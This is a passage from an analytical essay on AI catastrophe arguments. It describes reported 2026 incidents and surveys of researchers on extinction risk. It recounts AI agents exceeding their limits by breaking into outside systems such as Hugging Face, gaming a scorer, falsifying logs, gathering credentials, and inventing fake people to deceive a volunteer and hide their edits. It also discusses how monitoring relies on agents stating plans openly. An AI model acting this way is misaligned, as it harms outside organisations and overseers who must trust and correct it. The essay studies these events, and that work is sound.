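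Yudkowsky and Soares also have to assume that people will get almost no chance to correct a mistake. Carlsmith allows for warning shots, and for years in which companies and governments respond to them. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that there will be warnings, but they have to hold that lessons from weaker systems won't carry over to the first one people can't stop. This is easiest to believe if capability jumps suddenly, because if systems became more dangerous by small steps, people would have more failures to learn from before facing such a system. Thorstad's objections therefore weaken their argument more than Carlsmith's.

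Finally, their argument has to show that AI would cause extinction, while Carlsmith's has to show only a permanent loss of human power. For extinction, the AI must be indifferent to people, since even a little concern might lead it to leave them somewhere to live. It must also overcome the physical obstacles that RAND and Xing describe. Soares thinks the details of how it would do this don't matter, because a system that had improved itself far enough would find methods no human has thought of. He imagines one that could "start from almost nothing" and develop technology beyond today's weapons. Xing calls this kind of argument "handwaving" and says that laws must be based on a chain of evidence about the physical world.

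Soares is right that even if every method people can think of is ruled out, one they haven't thought of might still work. That is a reason to assign some probability to extinction, but not a good reason to call it the most likely outcome. Even a very capable system would start with whatever computers, money and helpers it could get, and some experiments take months no matter who designs them.

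## What the behaviour of AI systems has shown so far

Carlsmith was reasoning about AI agents that mostly didn't exist yet. By the summer of 2026, companies were testing tens of thousands of agents at a time, and some had broken into the computers of organisations unrelated to their tasks. Researchers can now check parts of his argument by observing whether such agents knowingly go beyond what their makers want, whether they gather access and resources along the way, and whether people catch them in time. The last steps of the argument remain untested, since no AI failure has come anywhere near disempowering humanity.

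### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline, but many got online, found a way to leave each other messages, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

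OpenAI then let three outside researchers read the messages and the reasoning the agents had written down as they worked. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved were copies of a single research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

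The agents were only trying to score well on a test. Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible, because the weakness doesn't lead to the hidden data. Within hours, agents stuck on these tasks had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they got each answer. They sought Hugging Face's files to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

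Wijk and colleagues sorted 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by their reasons for joining. Learning about the scorer was a reason for 97 of them, and getting credentials or shared infrastructure was also a reason for 66. These counts are approximate because the researchers used other AI agents to do the sorting and had no time to check it closely.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, the researchers found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried to do so.

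This is misalignment in Carlsmith's sense, because the agents were competently doing something that nobody at OpenAI wanted. A sceptic can still interpret the incident more mildly. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. The test was also unusual, because agents that have to hack something and can't do it the permitted way are among the most likely to hack something else. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

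A worried reader would reply that ordinary work also includes impossible tasks. An employee who can't finish a job is supposed to say so, and these agents had ample opportunity to stop. OpenAI concluded that the episode was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. These dates make it hard to believe that the incidents of that summer were a publicity stunt, a possibility some commentators raised, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

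### Open internet connections and disabled filters

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude might have got online. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

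Three versions of Claude responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, continued its attack in all four of its runs after recognising that the target was a real company. Mythos 5 first wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It published a booby-trapped piece of software that ran on 15 real systems. The newest, an unreleased research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

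Anthropic considers all this closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and that seems mostly fair. Someone who breaks into a building because the owner told him it was a film set has made a mistake about the building. That excuse is weaker for Opus 4.7, which had stopped making a similar mistake. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

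The UK government's AI Security Institute, or AISI, can't blame an accidental connection, because it gave its agents the internet on purpose. It wanted to see what they could do at full stretch, so it also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during one cybersecurity test in July:

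| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

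AISI had misconfigured some of the instructions so that the task seemed to have no legitimate solution, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task legitimately. AISI says it was previously unclear that a model with safety training needed to be told such things. The filters were off, but the models still had that training, which is meant to make them behave decently without filters.

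AISI's figures come to one run in 12, and Anthropic's to one in about 23,500. Much of the gap probably comes from what each counted. Most of Anthropic's tests had no internet connection, and it counted only successful break-ins, while AISI gave every agent a connection and also counted failed attempts. AISI's runs also weren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Neither figure measures how often AI agents misbehave in ordinary use.

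### Pursuing a score and wanting power

Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give a planner reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. These tests supported the part about resources fairly well. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its software, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a phone number, and failed. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access for the group, in case these turned out to be useful. Agents eventually gained full administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

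AI systems don't always try to avoid shutdown. OpenAI's agents repeatedly volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, so that the other agents could learn something about the scorer. One agent that could have kept running for a long time hesitated, then reasoned that its own chances were near zero anyway and that sacrifice was rational. This behaviour fits badly with the popular picture of a machine that wants to survive for its own sake, but it doesn't contradict the theory that a planner should value its survival only as far as survival helps it achieve its goal.

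None of the published findings describes an attempt to gain lasting control over people. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own or copying itself elsewhere. AISI's agents explored their sealed environment but didn't try to break out. OpenAI's agents tampered with their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts contain falsified results. Wijk and colleagues found that these were small tests of ways to fool the scorer, and saw only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive humans.

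An agent that breaks into a company to improve its score has a reason to do so only while the score is at stake, whereas a system with a standing drive for power would carry that aim from one task to the next. Developers can address the first problem by fixing the broken test or rewarding agents for admitting that they are stuck. Carlsmith thinks one way human correction could fail is that a system behaves well for years while it waits for an opportunity, but an agent that cares only about its current score has no reason to do this. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its *Risk Report* (2026), where it claims to find "no dangerous coherent misaligned goals" in its models and only limited misalignment that depends on context.

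Some people think the distinction will matter less as AI systems become more capable. A reader of Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, suggested that hiding information or influencing whoever is judging the task may help a system that is trying very hard to complete it. At present that means tampering with a log, but a system able to overpower the people who run the test could prevent anyone from giving it a low score.

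Agents with short-lived goals can also sustain a long-lived project without any one of them needing a long-term plan. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and far more time left, and the second agent then directed much of the work. After the period Wijk and colleagues studied, another set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the earlier agents' habits.

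Training could make such habits more general. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced it. It is still uncertain whether this caused the attack. Wijk and colleagues were not asked to examine how the behaviour arose, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to cover both questions and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

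These incidents are good evidence that agents will take resources they were never offered when a task seems to require it, but poor evidence that present agents want power for its own sake. The sacrificed runs suggest that they do not. This is only mildly reassuring about much more capable systems, because the argument for catastrophe applies whether a system seeks power for its own sake or to complete a task. A sceptic could answer that more capable systems might also get better at recognising what people want, as the newest Claude did when it stopped. Anthropic itself says that three isolated incidents are too few to show such a trend.

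### Whether people noticed in time

Carlsmith's fifth premise is that people do not correct the failures in time, and he expected warning shots to come first. OpenAI also uses the term "warning shots" for what happened.

OpenAI's staff responded poorly to the early signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. While repairing it, security staff deleted the message board without understanding what it was for, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and on 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's alarms led the company to the agents on 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

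Anthropic took longer to find its three incidents. The earliest dates from April, but it found all three in late July, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. AISI did best, since the behaviour it described began on 25 July, unusual network traffic set off an alert on 28 July, and staff shut everything down within about an hour.

A sceptic can argue that correction worked. Every intrusion ended, and the harm was tiny compared with the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. The companies changed their practices, and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI also reports that in later experiments its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more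 than a day before the breach.

Those numbers are encouraging, but if the hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the July attack, seven of the 700 attackers would remain, and it took only one to find working credentials and share them with the rest. The claim about monitoring comes from a company that already knew what to look for, and it depends on agents writing down their plans in plain words, as these did. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the agents were inclined to falsify the record of their actions but not to disguise their reasoning, and the researchers weren't sure why.

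Cotra calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". This is a prediction about future systems, and it could be true if the next such group of agents is better at hiding. July's agents were easy to notice because they crashed the service they were using. AISI's own conclusion, which is more modest and harder to dispute, is that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on an alert human.

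### How developers rate the risk

Anthropic publishes assessments of how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models in use in summer 2025. METR reviewed the report independently. Evan Hubinger, whose own estimate of more than 10% is about future systems, was one of the two internal reviewers.

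The rating has hardly changed since. In the June 2026 system card (a report on a model's pre-release tests) for Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. The July rating for Opus 5, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 5*, was again very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview, an earlier system.

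Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 is dated 24 July, the same day the company's reviewers identified the three break-ins. Over the next four days Mythos 5, which had a "very low" rating for catastrophic risk, carried out 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI counted. Nothing catastrophic happened, so this doesn't refute the rating, but it does show that a model with a very low rating can still invent fake people to deceive a volunteer. And because nobody has attached a number to "very low", the ratings can't be scored as forecasts can.

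Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the true risk is rising, because AI capabilities are improving faster than the methods for controlling them, and that the lack of a disaster so far is only modest evidence to the contrary. Arithmetic supports the second point. Five years without a disaster would have a probability of 95% if the risk were 1% a year and 99.5% if it were 0.1%, so such a period barely helps to tell the two risks apart. Small numbers of tests are also weak evidence. Even if AISI's 122 runs had been independent, seeing no attempt to break out would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one run in 40.

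### The International AI Safety Report

Governments set up a regular review of this evidence after a summit in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Its contributors disagree about as much as the field does. Hinton and the sceptic Arvind Narayanan were both senior advisers, and Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any one contributor.

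The report lists both unreliability and loss of control as risks from malfunctions. It separates risks that have already caused documented harm from those that are more uncertain but could be severe, and in February loss of control fitted the second group better. Some of the uncertainty is about how capable AI will become. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. People who expect different rates of progress will disagree about the danger, even if they read the same incident reports.

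Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Evidence about the risks emerges slowly, so acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. They also warn that evidence is becoming harder to collect, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in how they are tested. A model that can reliably recognise tests might behave well whenever anyone is checking. Mythos 5, by contrast, mistook the real internet for a test, and its mistake left a record for people to find.

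## Surveys of AI researchers

The people whose estimates appear in newspapers are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general think, because journalists sought them out or they chose to speak. Learning what other researchers think requires putting the same question to thousands of them, which AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has done four times. In its latest survey, about half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a comparably bad outcome. But when a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% named existential risk.

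Polls of this kind go back more than a decade. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom gave four groups of experts a brief questionnaire, which they describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked when machines would reach a high level of general intelligence and what risks the experts saw in it. The experts expected superintelligence to follow less than 30 years later. Bostrom is the philosopher whose list of instrumental goals Carlsmith used, and he and Müller both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Critics complain that later surveys were run by people already interested in the danger, and that complaint applies to this poll too. Müller and Bostrom also had to decide which groups counted as experts, a problem AI Impacts largely avoided by inviting everyone it could reach who had published in certain places.

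### Whom AI Impacts asked, and what

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. She explains the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). The first two rounds went to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. From 2023 the survey covered six venues and went to about 20,000 people. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received $50 each, and people who didn't reply got many reminders.

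The survey asks about catastrophe in two ways. One question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five possible long-run impacts on humanity. The options run from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", as reproduced in *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a page on the betting site Manifold.

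The other question asks directly for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It has three versions, which differ in the cause or the deadline:

- The general version asks about "future AI advances" causing this outcome.
- The loss-of-control version asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it.
- The 100-year version has the general wording and adds "within the next 100 years".

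Each respondent gets one of three versions of the question at random, and about 95% of the 2023 respondents answered theirs. Some readers mistakenly concluded that most people had skipped the subject, because only a fraction of the sample had answered each version.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Median answers | Mean, general version | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
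| 2016 | 352 | Somewhat above 15% | HLMI extremely bad: 5% | Not asked | — |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | HLMI extremely bad: 5%; general: 5%; loss of control: 10% | — | — |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | HLMI extremely bad: 5%; general: 5%; loss of control: 10%; 100-year: 5% | 16.2% | HLMI extremely bad: 38%; the other three: 41% to 51% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | General: 10% | 18.3% | Three versions pooled: 51% |

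The 2023 mean appears in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study in which researchers adapted the general question for an audience at Harvard. IFLScience quotes the shares for that year from the survey's own paper.

AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 round until September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* confirms the number of respondents. The risk figures in the table come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business site, which also reports that the survey went to 19,874 email addresses and drew 2,052 replies. The organisers then removed people they had invited by mistake. A Czech account, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, gives the same median (10%) and mean (18%). The 2023 round had over a thousand more respondents, so AI Impacts is wrong to call the 2024 round the largest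 survey of AI researchers at the time.

### Reading the averages

The 5% result for 2023 was a median, although IFLScience called it a mean. The mean was more than three times as high. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, their median is 5% and their mean is 16.2%, the same as the figures for the general version in 2023. The median is the middle answer, so a few very worried people can raise the mean without changing the median.

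A small change in answers can double the median, and that seems to be roughly what happened in 2024. Among the same five people, if the one who said 5% now says 10%, the median doubles but the mean rises by only one percentage point. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift around the middle can move the median from one popular answer to the next. On the general version of the question, somewhere between 41% and 50% of respondents gave 10% or more in 2023, and at least half did in 2024. The mean rose by about two percentage points. Worry probably increased a little, but even that is uncertain because the two rounds had different respondents and the response rate fell by a third.

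Another reason not to make much of the difference between 5% and 10% is that it probably comes from the wording of the questions. In both 2022 and 2023, the median was 5% for a catastrophe caused by AI advances in general and 10% for one caused by losing control of AI systems. The second can't be more probable than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts had assigned them at random, so differences between the groups are an unlikely explanation. The mention of control may have reminded people of a danger they had overlooked, or it may have made one scenario too vivid.

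The disagreement among researchers is much larger than any of these changes. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites figures for December 2024, when a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, the median answer was 10%, and a quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania concludes that "the field can't agree on anything". That is a bit strong, because about three quarters gave at least 1%, which is a lot for an outcome this bad. But he's right that there is no consensus on the size of the risk to defer to.

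Many respondents who see a risk of extremely bad outcomes are optimistic about AI overall. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one. The 2024 respondents were split over the pace of development. Portfolio reports that 34% would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 34% if it developed more slowly and 29% if it kept its current pace, although 72% wanted more research on AI safety.

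The year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving also moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2059, then 2047, and then 2042 in the latest. They put the automation of every occupation decades later, which is hard to reconcile with these dates. The median risk stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023 while the expected arrival date moved 14 years earlier, so researchers do not seem to think earlier arrival makes HLMI much more dangerous.

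### Who answered and who did not

The most serious criticism of these surveys is that they may have non-response bias, meaning that the people who answered differ in opinion from those who didn't. At least 83% of the people invited to each of the last three rounds did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the surveys would overstate how worried researchers are overall.

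Grace considers the people who start the survey but leave before the extinction questions. In 2023, about 5% of those who answered anything did not reach the end, and about 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. She assumes the worst case, that the missing people were always the least worried.

If 100 researchers start the survey and are ranked from least to most worried, the true median is the 50th person's answer. If the five least worried leave, she is 45th out of 95, at about the 47th percentile of the remaining answers. If the least worried 5% of those 95 then skip the question, she is about 40th out of 90, near the 45th percentile. Grace rounds the two positions to 47.5 and 45. In the 2023 data, the answer at both was still 5%, so people dropping out can't have created the 5% median.

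This bound works because so few people dropped out. If a share *d* of the group is missing and all of them are at the unworried end, the true median is at position (0.5 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*) in the recorded answers. When *d* is 0.05, that is the 47th percentile. But 85% of the people invited in 2023 never took part, and the formula gives a negative number when *d* is above 0.5, so this method can't bound the effect of leaving out people who never opened the survey.

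The median could also fall if non-respondents were only slightly more sceptical than respondents. The answer at the 45th percentile was 5%, which guarantees only that at least 55% of respondents gave 5% or more. If exactly 55% did, and 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. It might fall only to 3% or 4%, though, which would change the headline figure more than the substance.

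Grace says that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey this large. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This is a fair defence of her diligence, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be substantially biased.

Her better evidence about why people took part comes from asking respondents how much they had previously thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who could not remember thinking about it or said it had come up in conversation a few times, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Someone who has barely thought about a subject is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to spread alarm about it.

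Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more eager than others to take part. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the subject a great deal of thought, and most safety researchers would presumably be among them. If all of these respondents had given the highest estimates and were removed, the new median would be at about the 45th percentile of the full sample, where the answer is also 5%.

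A sample made up mainly of people drawn by the topic can give very different answers. Before the Harvard event on existential risk from AI began, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and the event took place more than two years after the 2023 survey. But those differences seem unlikely to explain a roughly tenfold gap.

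Other kinds of non-response seem to bias the estimates in different directions. Women were about a third less likely than average to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only around a tenth of the people invited. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher risk estimates. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 round think it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues used to compile the invitation list. Field and colleagues' interviews suggest that these researchers may be more likely than academics to expect explosive progress, so including more of them might well raise the estimates.

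The 5% median is unlikely to be the result of alarmed researchers being more willing to reply, though no one knows exactly what the majority who did not reply think. The 2024 result deserves more caution because fewer people replied. Still, the 51% who gave 10% or more in that round represent at least about 760 published researchers, regardless of what the others believe.

But the defence also gives a reason to trust the median less. If people who can't remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everybody else, that median is closer to a first reaction from people who know how AI systems work than to the result of much study. Grace points out that respondents who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, so reflection does not seem to make the worry go away. However, researchers who find the idea silly may stop thinking about it early, and would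 then be counted among those who had thought about it only a little.

### Question order and the organisers' interests

A survey can influence its respondents' answers by asking about frightening things first, and it can also drive sceptics away. Grace replies that half of the 2023 respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. The three-version question came at the end. About 15% of people who looked at the survey left without answering anything, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third.

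That makes it very unlikely that offended sceptics quit the survey in large numbers. It does less to answer the worry about leading questions. Respondents had already seen extinction used as an example in the question about HLMI before they were asked for a probability of extinction or disempowerment, which may have made the idea seem more respectable. The size of any such effect is unknown, but half the sample saw the everyday risks first, so comparing the two halves would be a good way to look for it.

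The organisers' connections have drawn more attention. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the questions and linked the survey to effective altruism, the movement that LeCun accuses of having an agenda. *What are AI researchers worried about?*, by the University College London team of O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), makes a similar complaint and describes AI Impacts as an organisation focused on existential risk.

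Grace doesn't deny the connection. She says that funding for this work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. In 2022 she sent some invitations with various logos, including that of Yudkowsky's institute, and others with none. All the combinations got response rates of 8% or 9% before reminders, though she admits this was not a careful experiment. She also notes that the median estimate for extremely bad outcomes was already 5% in 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts.

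The evidence about logos is thin, but the rest is reasonable, and readers can check the calculations because AI Impacts links to a reanalysis of the 2023 data with open-source code. The organisers' interests matter more in the choice of questions. People who worry about extinction decided to ask thousands of researchers about it. That isn't dishonest, but the answers can't show how often the researchers would have thought about extinction without being asked.

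### What respondents mean by 5%

People who rarely work with small probabilities might write 5% when they mean something like one in a million. There is some support for this from another study, in which one group gave far lower extinction probabilities when they had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that a person who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to use a whole number would write 0 or 1. She also points to the many respondents who gave 10%, 50% or more, because it is unclear what they meant if 5% means almost nothing.

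She is probably right that most respondents who write 5% don't really believe the risk is closer to one in a million. It is harder to dismiss the milder objection that they may mean only that catastrophe is unlikely but can't be ruled out, and that they might have written 2% or 10% on another day. The effect of the loss-of-control wording fits this reading. If so, the answers tell us something about whether researchers take the risk seriously, but very little about whether it is 3% or 8%.

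Critics also point out, and Grace agrees, that the question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so the answers can't give a probability for extinction alone. Grace suspects that the share for literal extinction is low, because some respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind. Gizmodo still titled its article *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*.

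O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking researchers for such a number at all. They argue that knowing how to build AI does not give anyone privileged knowledge of how it will affect humanity, and that a survey of predictions hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Grace agrees that the estimates are unreliable as forecasts. She defends them on the narrower ground that people used to say nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk, which would have been reassuring if true. Her surveys do refute that claim, and they also show the variety of opinion quite well if readers look at the quartiles as well as the median.

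### What researchers name when nobody prompts them

O'Donovan and colleagues took the opposite approach and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents could write whatever they liked.

To find participants, the team collected the names of people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of a large online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. They invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and offered no payment. The survey was open for a month in June and July 2024. About three quarters of those who replied worked in universities or research organisations.

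The question drew 3,718 answers. A researcher read a tenth of them and drafted a set of categories, the team refined it, and they then sorted all the answers by hand. One answer could go into as many as three categories. These are some of the results:

| Main worry | Share |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
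| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk ranks well down the list, but even the most common worry accounts for little more than a tenth of the answers. The ranking also depends heavily on how the team defined its categories. An answer about humans losing their agency to AI systems went under disempowerment, and one about high-stakes decisions by AI whose interests might differ from ours went under alignment. AI Impacts' respondents might have had either in mind. Existential risk, alignment and disempowerment add up to at most 8.4%. Including the categories for advanced AI and unspecified safety raises the maximum to 12%, so even on the broadest count most researchers name something else. Answers that belong in more than one category would lower these totals. A fair comparison would group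 the other worries just as broadly. O'Donovan and colleagues combined malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use and got nearly 25%.

Answers to the other questions were fairly optimistic. Of those surveyed, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. About half agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who thought it was not inevitable. We would expect this difference if concern depends partly on accepting the first step of the argument for catastrophe, that such AI can be built.

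Grace thinks this survey is weaker than hers, and she has a point about non-response. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed are 4.3% of the people invited. They offered no payment, so researchers with little interest in the subject had less reason to take part, and they acknowledge that people who like answering such questions may differ from other researchers. Grace also criticises them for excluding 20% of completed surveys, but her own project has since removed 23% of the replies to its 2024 round, so the two surveys no longer differ very clearly in this respect.

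### How both results can be true

An open question about a researcher's greatest worry records only the worry she ranks first, whereas a request for a probability measures one worry on its own. A researcher might be certain that AI will make misinformation worse, think it may well take her job, and see a 5% chance that humanity will at some point permanently lose control to machines. She would answer 5% in the AI Impacts survey and name misinformation in the University College London survey. If every researcher answered as she did, the AI Impacts median would be 5%, and nobody in the University College London survey would name existential risk.

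The 2024 AI Impacts survey also suggests that researchers think roughly this way. It asked how much concern various developments over the next thirty years deserve. Portfolio reports that 83% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for false information, such as deepfakes, 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Misinformation therefore ranks higher in this survey too, but 46% is far more than 3% because respondents could be concerned about several things at once.

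The University College London result therefore suggests only that few researchers put existential risk first. It is not evidence that 97% of them dismiss the risk, though the team has sometimes come close to suggesting this. For example, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a post about the survey on the website of the British research programme Responsible AI UK, has the subtitle "Our survey suggests not".

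Still, the two results are somewhat hard to reconcile. Someone who really expected a 10% chance of being killed along with her whole family would be unlikely to name hype as her biggest concern. Perhaps many respondents are thinking of the distant future, since two of AI Impacts' three versions of the question have no deadline and the third allows a century. Perhaps they picture a loss of control that people could survive. Or perhaps they wrote down a number that they don't feel or act on, just as most people don't feel or act on their lifetime risk of dying in a car. We can't tell which explanation is right without asking the same researchers both questions. But under any of them, a typical researcher's 10% reflects a much less urgent concern than Hubinger's, which was about everyone dying within ten years.

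### Smaller polls, and a study with a different threshold

Researchers answered both large surveys before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and other organisations in the summer of 2026. The polls taken since then are tiny. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published on AI, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good, and 9.7%, or ten people, expected it to be extremely negative. 30.4% found it "very plausible" that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. A "major risk" need not mean extinction, and "plausible" is not a probability, so we cannot tell from these figures whether opinion has changed since 2024.

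The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60% to 80%, while others called it low and the evidence for it very weak. A third group said too little is known to make any estimate. People with that view have no good way to answer a question that calls for a number, as AI Impacts' does. Very few of AI Impacts' respondents skipped the question, so some of the answers of 5% or 10% may have come from people who would rather have said they had no idea.

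*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their views after seeing what the others said. It involved 272 experts, broadly defined; the listed authors include people from a bank and an animal welfare programme as well as from AI governance institutes. The experts compared many kinds of risk and, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, considered who is most exposed to each risk and who has the duty and the ability to deal with it. The study's threshold for a "catastrophic" outcome is far below human extinction, so an expert could rate a catastrophe from AI as quite likely and still think it almost certain that humanity will survive and remain in control.

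## Forecasting tournaments and standing expert panels

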